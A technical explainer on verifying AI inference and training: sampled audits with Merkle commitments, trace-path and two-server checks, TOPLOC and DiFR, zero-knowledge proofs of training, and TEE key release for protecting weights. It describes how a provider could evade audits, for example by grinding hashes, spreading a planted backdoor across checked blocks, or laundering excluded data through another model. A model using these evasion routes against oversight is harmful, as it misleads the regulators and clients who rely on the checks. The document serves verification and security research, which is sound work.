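Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation require so much computation because they cover every step of every answer. A verifier who mainly wants to catch a provider that cheats regularly can check a few answers at random instead. This works only if the provider must commit to its records before it learns which answers the verifier will check.

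### Commit first, then draw

Suppose the laboratory serves a million answers in a day. It hashes a record of each one, containing the prompt, the answer and the settings. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and publishing the final value commits the laboratory to all million records. To open one record, the laboratory gives the verifier that record and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree (because $2^{20}$ is about a million). With SHA-256, these hashes take up 640 bytes. The verifier recomputes the published value from the record and the hashes, without seeing the other records.

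Now the verifier draws $k$ records at random and checks each one. If a fraction $f$ of the answers is false, one check misses with probability $1-f$, and all $k$ checks miss with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of finding at least one false answer is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1 per cent of the answers are false, 300 checks find at least one false answer with a probability of $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. If only one answer in 1,000 is false, the probability falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. In either case, the same number of checks works about as well for a billion answers as for a million.

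The laboratory must not be able to influence the draw. In a full zero-knowledge proof, a hash can replace the verifier's random numbers because a cheat has almost no chance of success on each attempt. With sampling, a cheating laboratory might have a 5 per cent chance. It could change an irrelevant detail, recompute the hash and try again, and after about 20 attempts it would probably get a draw that missed every false answer. Anchuri and colleagues treat a secure version without a live verifier as an open problem. A regulator who was not present has to trust whoever made the draw, unless the random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls, such as a lottery held after the laboratory published its commitment.

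### When one false answer does the harm

Sampling is a poor defence against a laboratory that needs to cheat only once. Suppose the laboratory's model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in one of the auditor's 500 tests, and the laboratory replaced that answer with a refusal. An auditor who checks 50 answers has a 10 per cent chance of finding the replacement. A 95 per cent chance requires checking 475, which is almost as much work as checking all 500.

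Sampling can work well against a company that saves money by serving a cheaper model, however, even if each answer is very unlikely to be checked. Suppose the cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per answer and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000. Any penalty above one dollar per detected answer then makes cheating unprofitable on average. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this approach to train a reasoning model with the help of untrusted computers. The computers' operators earn rewards for valid batches of answers and incur penalties for invalid ones, and they don't know which batches the verifier will check. A fine is less of a deterrent to a government, or to a company that expects one false result to be worth billions.

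### Opening one path through the network

The same idea works inside a single answer. In Anchuri and colleagues' March 2026 paper, the provider, having already committed to the weights, commits to every intermediate number the model computes, together called the trace. The client then picks one number in the output at random and follows it back to the prompt.

Leaving aside the curved function that follows, a neuron (one of these intermediate numbers) with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 1 should have the value $2\times4+3\times1=11$. The provider opens the inputs and weights, and the client computes the sum. A provider that wants the value to be 12 can claim that the second input was 4 instead of 3. The sum is then correct, but the provider also has to justify the 4. The client then picks one of the two inputs at random and repeats the check one layer further down. If it picks the false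 one, the provider has to falsify something in that layer too, and so on until the path reaches the prompt, which the client knows.

On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and 0.007 milliseconds for each opening. A full proof with zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same computer. The new method cut verification time from zkLLM's 2.36 seconds to 12.44 milliseconds, but increased the proof size from 183 KB to about 3.4 MB. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because zkLLM is no longer the fastest system. The trace covered 64 tokens, which FlashProve could prove in about 0.6 seconds at its reported rate, though on a much more powerful GPU. That is still about a hundred times as long as committing to the trace.

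In exchange, the client gives up the guarantee that a full proof offers. Anchuri and colleagues replace it with an assumption that they call trace separation: if two models give substantially different outputs, their intermediate numbers also differ substantially. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ be the chance that this assumption fails for a given model and prompt, and $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ the chance that a random path misses a difference that exists. A provider that honestly runs the wrong model then escapes with a probability of at most

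$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}+\varepsilon_{\text{test}}.$$

Nobody has derived these two values from theory, so the evidence for the method is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5 per cent. The average difference along the sampled paths rose from roughly 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge a trace by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. Over about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery differed from the genuine numbers by 0.373. In another attack, which swapped the most and least likely tokens, the smallest difference was 0.031.

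These results are encouraging but indirect, because they measure a trace's distance from the genuine one, which the client doesn't have. The client can check only whether the opened numbers are consistent with one another, the weights and the prompt.

A provider that can forge any trace has a stronger attack than these. It can concentrate the lie in one neuron of a layer $N$ neurons wide, which a random path passes through with a probability of only $1/N$. Layers in Llama 2 7B are at least 4,096 wide, so a 95 per cent chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. Separate proofs for each path would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the model, and the client would be better off downloading the weights and running the prompt itself. Anchuri and colleagues accept that protection against arbitrary cheating on language models remains an open problem.

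Their method also doesn't keep the weights secret. About half of each proof consists of weights in readable form, so a client with thousands of queries could collect much of the model.

### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee to a client who can hire two servers, as long as at least one is honest. Both servers hold the weights and run the same prompt. If they give the same answer, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their computations differ and recomputes only that step.

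Suppose the computation starts with 3 and doubles it eight times. Server A reports 768 and server B reports 784. The referee asks both for their value after step 4, and both report 48. After step 6, A has 192 and B has 196, so the error is in step 5 or 6. After step 5, both have 96. The referee doubles 96, gets 192 and rejects B's answer.

Each question halves the stretch that could contain the error. The trace in the experiment above has about 50 million numbers, so 26 rounds would be enough. A neuron depends on many earlier ones, so each server also commits at every position to a hash of everything before it. If the hashes match at a position, the servers agree on the whole computation up to there.

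This method needs no assumption about how traces differ, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum already use it to settle disputes. If one server is honest, the referee always accepts the right answer. But if both servers give the same false answer, no dispute arises and the referee checks nothing. The client therefore relies on the servers not colluding, as in secure multiparty computation, but without the secrecy, because each server holds all the weights and sees the prompt.

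Rounding also causes a practical problem, because the referee compares exact values and two honest servers with different GPUs will often round differently. The referee would then reject one of them for a harmless difference.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

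The order of additions varies with the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which part of the model handles a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B. The model always selected its most likely token, with no deliberate randomness, but the runs produced 80 different outputs.

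Software that fixes the order of additions can remove this variation when the model, program and type of GPU stay the same, so the verifier can require an exact match. But many providers use several types of GPU and their own software, so a verifier usually needs to decide how much difference to tolerate. The same problem arises when training is rerun, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addresses it by training at higher precision and sharing the rounding decisions.

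### TOPLOC and DiFR

TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) at Prime Intellect, compares numbers from the model's last hidden layer. The provider records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the provider's record. Rounding shifts the numbers slightly, but a different model changes them much more. In Ong and colleagues' own tests on several types of GPU, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

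TOPLOC uses one tolerance for all models. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, write that this makes it miss smaller changes, such as some forms of quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time). They also identify a more basic weakness. A provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and record valid values, so the record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

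Their main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. Many programs for serving models choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. The verifier measures the gap between its highest total and its total for the provider's token. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.4 for "grey", 5.3 for "blue" and 2.1 for "green". If the provider's text has "grey", the gap is zero. For "blue" it is 0.1, which rounding might explain, and for "green" it is 3.3, which suggests a different model or a deliberate change. The seed has to be fixed in advance, or the provider could try different seeds until it got the word it wanted.

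The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. To set this threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on two types of GPU, alone and in groups of four, and measured the gaps in these honest runs. They then tested the method on three models with up to 30 billion weights. They scored its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

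Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text to detect. When a provider had stored the model's working memory in 8 bits, Token-DiFR needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the mixture-of-experts model, with several types of GPU counted as honest, the standard version failed to detect a slight increase in randomness, but a version that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it.

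A variant called Activation-DiFR also compares intermediate numbers, after compressing them with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods of this type. But like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

The tolerance depends partly on a judgement about which runs count as honest. One widely used program, running the correct mixture-of-experts model, produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left this program out of their honest runs. If they had included it, the tolerance would have been wide enough for a provider to use the 8-bit shortcut undetected.

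The detection formula also applies to false alarms. If each check has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest provider has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 separate checks. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, each check would need a false alarm rate of about one in 6,000. It is therefore safer to treat an alarm as a reason for further checks than as proof of fraud. Averaging over thousands of tokens also means that the result applies to the whole batch, so a single altered answer can go undetected.

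These methods need far less computing than full proofs. A model reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one, according to Karvonen and colleagues, so rerunning 1 per cent of answers adds 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to the computing. At that rate, two or three extra GPUs would be enough to check 1,000 GPUs that write answers, whereas full proofs for 1,000 GPUs that read prompts would take about 70,000.

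However, the verifier needs the weights to rerun the model. If the weights are public, anyone can check a provider's answers, at least for requests without deliberate randomness, but a dishonest provider could recognise those requests and serve only them correctly. If the weights are secret, the rerun has to be done by someone the laboratory trusts with them, or in a place where nobody can read them.

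### What an attacker has to break

Combining methods can make cheating harder or easier, depending on how the verifier uses them. If the verifier requires two independent pieces of evidence for the same claim, an attacker must forge both, but if one piece relies on the other, breaking either is enough. Combining methods can also weaken secrecy, because every system that holds a readable copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them.

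| Combination | To pass off a false answer | To read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers rerun inside a TEE | One is enough: escape the sample or forge the attestation | Break the TEE |
| A random path, proved in zero knowledge | One is enough: defeat the path test or break the proof | Find a leak in the proof |
| Two servers, with the disputed step proved in zero knowledge | Two protections must fail: both servers, or one server and the proof | Break into either server |
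| TEEs from two vendors that must agree | Both vendors' protections must fail | Break either TEE |
| A full zero-knowledge proof made inside a TEE | Break the proof; breaking the TEE doesn't help | Break the TEE or find a leak in the proof |

Gloria Z describes a version of the sampled rerun. All encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks items from it at random. The operator shows that these items belong to an earlier commitment, then repeats the computation in a confidential virtual machine that hides the model and the data from the auditor. So far, researchers have tried such protocols only with a small model inside a processor's TEE.

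Suppose the sample misses a cheat 5 per cent of the time, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the laboratory has a stolen attestation key. The probability that the laboratory escapes detection is then $1-0.95\times0.98$, or about 7 per cent, which is higher than either risk alone. If the TEE is in the laboratory's own building, the weights never leave it, but the laboratory has all the time it needs to extract a key. If the TEE is in the auditor's building, the laboratory can't easily tamper with the chip, but the auditor could try to extract the weights. In both cases, the laboratory can run its main service at full speed on ordinary machines, so it can still read its customers' prompts.

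Zero-knowledge proofs of selected steps would remove the main drawback of Anchuri and colleagues' method, which is that it reveals weights. They propose having the provider prove that the numbers on the chosen path satisfy the right equations without revealing them, but they haven't built this. It could take far less computation than proving a full pass, since a path involves roughly a million multiplications and a full pass about seven billion per token. The proof would also have to cover the hashes that link the path to the commitments. The same technique could settle a dispute between two servers without showing the referee any weights, though both servers would still hold the whole model.

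Requiring two vendors to agree, like hiring two servers, forces an attacker to defeat two protections to pass off a false answer. The benefit depends on how independent the vendors are. Gloria Z argues that vendors headquartered in the same country are probably not enough for an international treaty, since one government could pressure both. If the vendors' chips also do the arithmetic, their results will differ slightly, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance, and an attacker can make changes within it without breaking either chip.

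Making a full proof inside a TEE separates the risk of a leak from the risk of a false result. The laboratory could send its weights, and the auditor its questions, into a TEE that runs the test and produces the proof. Someone who broke the TEE could read the weights and questions but still couldn't forge an answer, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on where it was made. This would suit a laboratory and an auditor who can accept a small risk of a leak but not a false result. It would take all the computing that a full proof requires, plus the slowdown from the TEE.

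## Proving how a model was trained

Suppose the laboratory in our example claims that it kept a collection of papers on dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Poor answers to questions about pathogens wouldn't prove this, because a model trained on the papers could give poor answers even if it were capable of better ones. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

### The claim in full

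Training starts from a set of weights, $\theta_0$, which are usually random. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, $B_t$, and measures how badly the model predicts them. This quantity is the loss, $L$. The program then computes the gradient, $g_t$, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

$$g_t=\nabla L(\theta_t;B_t),\qquad (\theta_{t+1},s_{t+1})=\mathrm{Update}(\theta_t,s_t,g_t).$$

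Here $s_t$ is the state of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight.

The laboratory claims that $T$ of these steps turned $\theta_0$ into the weights behind its published commitment, using batches from a committed data set in an order set by a random seed. The amount of computing follows from the same facts. By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens needs about $4.8\times10^{22}$ operations. This figure excludes discarded experiments.

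The proof must also cover how the starting weights $\theta_0$ were generated. A laboratory that could choose them freely could secretly train on the pathogen papers, claim that the resulting weights were random, and then prove that every later step was correct. It therefore has to generate the starting weights by a published method from a seed that it did not choose alone.

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving a claim about one answer. An error in step 10 changes the weights in every later step, so the verifier can't just check the last step. Each step also takes more computation than an inference because it includes a backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first. For every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights.

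Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference. If the prover multiplies every number by 256 and drops the fractional part, as in the earlier example, an update of 0.001 becomes 0.256 and then zero. A thousand such updates should raise a weight by 1, but the rounded weight would never change. A proof of training therefore needs a finer scale, and the laboratory has to train the model in the same arithmetic, because weights trained in ordinary floating point would drift away from those in the proof.

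### One step, proved and chained

Suppose a model has a single weight, 3, which it multiplies by its input. A training example has input 2 and correct answer 5. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is 1 and the gradient is $2\times(6-5)\times2=4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is $3-0.1\times4=2.6$. The prover commits to the old weight, the example and the new weight, then proves that these calculations produce the new weight from the other two.

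In a language model, sumcheck handles the matrix products in the forward and backward passes, and tables handle softmax and the other nonlinear functions, along with their derivatives. The finer scale would make a single table of exponentials too long to use. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting each input into digits. In decimal, for example, $e^{-37}=e^{-30}\times e^{-7}$, so two tables with ten rows each can replace one with a hundred. It uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 rows.

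*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that connects the proofs of successive training steps. After the first step, the prover has a proof that the new weights are correct. Each later proof covers its own step's arithmetic and shows that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier needs only the latest one. That proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

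Kaizen was a large advance. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier practical protocols, such as one by Garg and colleagues from 2023, as largely restricted to demonstration models such as logistic regression, a simple statistical method. But Kaizen's prover still takes 15 minutes per training step on a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take one prover nearly three years. The system in *zkLLMPoT* avoids this problem by testing the finished model instead of proving its history.

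A laboratory that kept the weights from every training step could have separate machines prove separate steps, then merge the proofs in pairs. A thousand machines might finish in just over a day, but together they would do at least as much computing as one machine would.

| System | Model | One step | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | Eight layers, 10 million weights | 64 examples | under 1 s |
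| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 16 images | 15 min |
| Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER* | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | – | 70 s |
| Liao and colleagues | OPT-13B, 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | One example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |

These times are hard to compare because the hardware and the networks differ. *zkDL* ran on a GPU. An image network like VGG-11 uses each weight many times per image. Recurrent networks, which Li and Fan studied, process a sequence one element at a time and use the same weights at each step.

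The 13-billion-weight result covers only a restricted kind of training called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside some of them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a pair with a short side of 16 has under 1 per cent as many weights. The prover still has to pass the data forwards and the gradient backwards through the whole model, but it updates only the thin matrices. The proof of the update uses only additions and multiplications, so it doesn't cover the Adam optimiser, which also needs square roots and division.

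At about 13 minutes per example, generating proofs for 1,000 examples would take over nine days on the single A100 that Liao and colleagues used. Their system doesn't merge the proofs into one, so the verifier would need about an hour to check them at 3.73 seconds each. That might be acceptable for a small but important adjustment to a model, but it is far too slow for training a model from scratch.

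FlashProve's speed on inference suggests that proofs of training could be faster. If a training prover matched its 110 tokens a second on the forward pass and took three times as long for the whole training step, proving a run on 10 trillion tokens would take about 8,600 GPU-years, or over ten months on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate is optimistic, because FlashProve has no backward pass or optimiser, and its arithmetic may be too coarse for training.

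### Proving that the noise was random

A laboratory may also need to prove that it protected the people whose records it trained on. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. For a training procedure $M$, any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

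Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The training program achieves this by capping the gradient from each example and adding random noise. If the cap is 10 and two examples have gradients of 4 and 50, the program cuts the 50 to 10, adds the two to get 14, then adds noise of, say, −3 to get 11.

Noise usually makes the model a little worse, so the laboratory has a reason to skip it, and the finished weights don't readily show whether it did. The proof therefore has to cover where the noise came from, because the laboratory could set the noise to zero if it chose the values, and the verifier could subtract any noise it knew.

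One solution is for the laboratory and the verifier to both contribute to the random seed. For example, the laboratory commits to 70 without revealing it, the verifier replies with 45, and the seed is 14, the remainder when their sum, 115, is divided by 101. The laboratory can't predict the 45 when it commits, and the verifier never learns the 70. The laboratory then proves that it generated the noise from this seed.

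According to Liang and colleagues, a certificate of this kind from 2024 could take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The same methods would require a prohibitive amount of computation for a language model.

### Rerunning some of the training

If the laboratory is willing to show someone its data and weights, that person can repeat the training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh propose a trusted auditor who does this and checks that the weights match exactly. They match only if the trainer's and auditor's GPUs round the same way. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the difference affects every later step. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the record.

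In one comparison, training took 11 seconds and auditing took 13.5, so the auditor did about as much work as the trainer. The paper reports a 220-fold advantage over Kaizen for this method. But the auditor learns everything, and no auditor is likely to have enough chips to repeat months of frontier-scale training.

The laboratory can instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimiser state, and let the verifier rerun a few stretches of training between them. The Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for each weight, so at four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for a model with a trillion weights.

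AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, applies this idea to fine-tuning (training an existing model further). A client sends data to a company, which uses it to fine-tune a secret model, and the client wants to know that the company did the work as agreed. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. The company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. Afterwards, the client picks blocks at random, and a TEE on the company's side recomputes them. The numbers leaving one block must match those entering the next, so the company can't add extra training between blocks. The client never sees the weights, and the main run uses ordinary GPUs.

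AFTUNE made fine-tuning 11 to 36 per cent slower on two language models, which had 8 and 14 billion weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, training on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds instead of 63 and stored 146 GB of data. At that rate, a run with 100,000 examples would store about 7 TB.

The TEE took 48 seconds to check each block. The detection rates in the paper imply that this run had between 120 and 150 blocks, so one TEE would need between one and a half and two hours to check them all, roughly a hundred times as long as the training took. Several TEEs can share the work, but the client still has good reason to check only a sample of the blocks.

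Checking a sample of blocks is more likely to catch cheating that affects more of the run. If the company skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks catches the skipping 87 per cent of the time. If it poisons 10 per cent of the examples and groups them together, checking 20 per cent of the blocks at random catches the poisoning 36 per cent of the time. If the client checks only blocks where data enter the model, it catches the poisoning 98 per cent of the time with half as many checks.

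As with sampled answers, a single act of tampering is harder to detect. If the company changes a tenth of the weights at one step, the client has to check half of all blocks to have a 50% chance of noticing.

AFTUNE also has to tolerate rounding differences. In the paper's experiments, changes large enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger) were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training. This suggests that AFTUNE can detect such a change if it is made all at once. But each check starts from recorded values, so a company might spread a change over thousands of blocks and stay within the tolerance in every one.

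*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also describes a way to test declared data without repeating any training. A model temporarily predicts examples unusually well just after training on them. A verifier can take a checkpoint and test whether the model shows this effect on the batches that the laboratory says it used just before. If it doesn't, the laboratory probably didn't use those batches when it claimed. The verifier needs the examples to run the test, so the test works better for detecting documents that the laboratory declared but never used than documents that it used but never declared. The paper also proposes that the trainer commit to its random seed in advance, so that it can't pick a convenient one later.

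### An attested training run

If the whole run takes place in TEEs, the verifier doesn't have to sample. The training program hashes each batch as it arrives, counts the steps, and includes the results in the bundle that the chip signs. In simplified form, the laboratory gets

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_k(m,\ c_0,\ c_D,\ T,\ c_T),$$

where $k$ is the chip's signing key, $m$ the measurement of the training program, $c_0$ and $c_T$ the commitments to the first and last weights, $c_D$ a running hash of all the batches in order, and $T$ the number of steps. The regulator can then compare $c_T$ with the commitment for the model in use, and $c_D$ with the declared data.

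The slowdown depends on which chips do the arithmetic. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, training the image model ViT-Large took 6.8 seconds normally and 210.7 seconds entirely inside a TEE, about 31 times as long. The paper concludes that such training is impractical even for small models, which is probably too pessimistic for GPUs with their own protection. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s, training steps took only 11 to 24 per cent longer.

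Neither result covers a run on thousands of chips. The machines in such a run constantly average their gradients, and one unprotected machine could send gradients computed from undeclared data, so every machine would have to check the attestations of the machines it exchanges gradients with. Machines also fail during long runs, so the record has to show that each replacement ran the same program and resumed from the right checkpoint.

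An operator could also copy a checkpoint and start a second branch of the run with different data, producing a separate model. The declared branch would still have a valid record, but that record can't be used to detect the other model, which is a problem for verification across whole data centres. The commitment to the final weights does prevent the operator from presenting one branch's record as the history of the other.

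### Several owners of data

Secure multiparty computation is useful when several owners want to train one model without showing each other their data. Three hospitals, for example, might each have too few records of a rare disease to train a useful model alone. They could split their records into shares, train on the shares, and reveal only the finished model. HashCloak, a cryptography firm, describes combining this approach with zero-knowledge proofs for logistic regression. The owners train the model privately, and a proof can show that a hidden data set produced it.

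The amount of data involved rules this out for large language models. SIGMA, the two-server system with a dealer, used 419 GB of keys for one forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If a backward pass needed twice as much as a forward pass, 100,000 training steps on one example each would use about 126,000 TB of keys. Even then, one hospital could enter invented records, and the protocol would hide them just as it hides real ones.

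### Data that the laboratory did not use

The regulator in the example cares about papers that the laboratory claims it left out of training. A proof of every step can help check that claim, even though it covers only declared data. Each step determines the next set of weights exactly, so an undeclared batch would have changed the weights and broken the chain of steps. The same reasoning applies to a full rerun with an exact match, but a sampled rerun leaves some steps unchecked.

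| Route | Declared data | Undeclared data in the same run | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Proof that the run used them | Ruled out | The prover |
| Full, exact rerun | The same weights come out | Ruled out | The auditor |
| Sampled rerun in a TEE | Checked in the sampled blocks | Possible in the other blocks | The trainer; the verifier need not |
| Attested run | Hashed as they arrive | Ruled out if every machine is protected | Whoever supplies them |
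| Secure multiparty computation | Each owner knows its own | Each owner has to trust the others | Each owner sees only its own |

The entries marked "ruled out" depend on the assumption that the starting weights were random. A separate proof is still needed to show that the declared data doesn't include the pathogen papers.

A laboratory can prove that a paper wasn't in its training data without publishing the data. It hashes every training document, sorts the hashes, commits to the sorted list, and proves that the list is in order and matches the data used in training. Suppose 35 and 78 are neighbours on the list. A paper whose hash is 50 would have to come between them, so the laboratory opens those two entries and the regulator can see that the paper isn't on the list.

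This works only for exact copies, because adding one comma to a paper completely changes its hash. The laboratory could instead prove that it ran an agreed filter on every document and that the filter flagged none of them. That would catch lightly edited copies, but proving it for trillions of tokens would take much more computing, and the filter might miss things.

A laboratory could get around both checks by training a separate, undeclared model on the pathogen papers, having that model explain their contents in new words, and adding the explanations to the declared data. None of the original papers would be on the list, and every step of the declared run would be correct. To catch this, the regulator would have to ask where each document came from. Allen and colleagues point out, however, that a trusted computer can confirm that data came from a particular website, but not that the data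 are correct.

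## Protecting model weights

A laboratory that can prove how it trained a model can still have the weights stolen. How well each approach prevents theft depends on who can read the weights while the model is running.

A TEE hides the weights from the machine's operator, but a zero-knowledge proof hides them only from the verifier, so a thief who breaks into the prover's machines finds them unprotected. Proofs may also give thieves more machines to target, since a company that proved every answer would need a great many provers. However, a proof removes one reason to give the verifier a copy of the weights. In secure multiparty computation, no server has the whole model, but the computation is far too slow for a public service. A laboratory that wants to protect a large model in use therefore has to rely on trusted hardware, and the protection then depends heavily on who can obtain one decryption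 key.

### How the key reaches the model

In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, published a design for releasing that key. Suppose the laboratory wants the cloud company to serve its model without being able to read it. In the version set out in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this takes six steps:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one, which stays in a key service. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
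2. The cloud company starts a TEE that contains a loader, a program that can decrypt and run a model but has no secrets of its own.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys. It sends the key service an attestation that covers the public key, together with the encrypted key to the weights.
4. The key service, also called a key broker, checks the attestation against the laboratory's policy.
5. If everything matches, the broker decrypts the key to the weights, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back. The cloud company passes this message on but can't read it.
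6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering requests.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar sequence and lists reasons to refuse a key, including old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, a disabled security feature, and a GPU in an unapproved state.

Since the loader contains no secrets, the laboratory can let everyone read its code. The auditor and the cloud company can look for anything that would send the questions or answers elsewhere, and the laboratory can look for anything that would leak the weights. One loader can run many models, so it doesn't need frequent changes, which means fewer chances to introduce a flaw.

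### Where to keep the key

A thief who controls the broker doesn't need to attack the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

| Where the broker runs | Who could get the key | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the laboratory's account there | Easy to set up |
| A machine that belongs to the laboratory | Anyone who breaks into that machine | The laboratory has to build a secure service that checks attestations correctly |
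| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE | The same engineering, and some TEEs have nowhere to store a key between restarts |

With the first option, an intruder who takes over the laboratory's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, add themselves to the list of authorized users, and ask the service to decrypt the weights. The laboratory can reduce the risk by logging every decryption and, for an especially dangerous model, by keeping the broker disconnected except when a server needs the key.

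Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's attempt to build such a system. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine. Most of the serving software, which may change often, stays outside and has no access to readable weights. The loader accepts only programs with a signature showing that several engineers have reviewed the code, so one rogue employee couldn't easily add a program that copies the weights. But not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic described the work as early research.

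### Weights on a customer's machines

Some customers, such as governments that want their data to stay in the country, insist on running a model on machines they control. The laboratory then has to protect the weights from the customer. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest.

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a server must present. The laboratory and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign it. The broker must settle in advance which manifest it will accept, because otherwise a thief could write a permissive one and sign it with their own keys. After receiving the key, the server must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop answering and erase the key.

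Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, demonstrates the rule in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). The broker releases a key when the server reports the approved measurement and refuses when it reports that of a modified program. However, the demonstration uses synthetic reports, a placeholder key and no TEE.

The public test suite has similar gaps. The reference software passes all 91 cases, but Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that they rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A pass shows that the broker makes the right decision about the evidence it receives, but not that a real chip would keep the weights secret or that a real server would erase the key. Siddique acknowledges that a program can mark a key as wiped while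 traces of it remain in memory.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. That is more relevant evidence, but a laboratory would still have to test the machines its customer plans to use.

### Taking access back

A broker can stop releasing a key, but it can't take back a copy that a thief has made. If a server becomes untrustworthy after receiving a key, revocation therefore helps only if the server's software still erases the key when instructed.

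Attackers can also exploit old software. The laboratory might find a flaw in version 1 of its loader and move to version 2, but leave version 1 on the approved list. An attacker could then start version 1 on a genuine chip, pass every check, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack (an enclave is another name for a TEE). The laboratory has to remove the old measurement as soon as it can move its servers to the new version.

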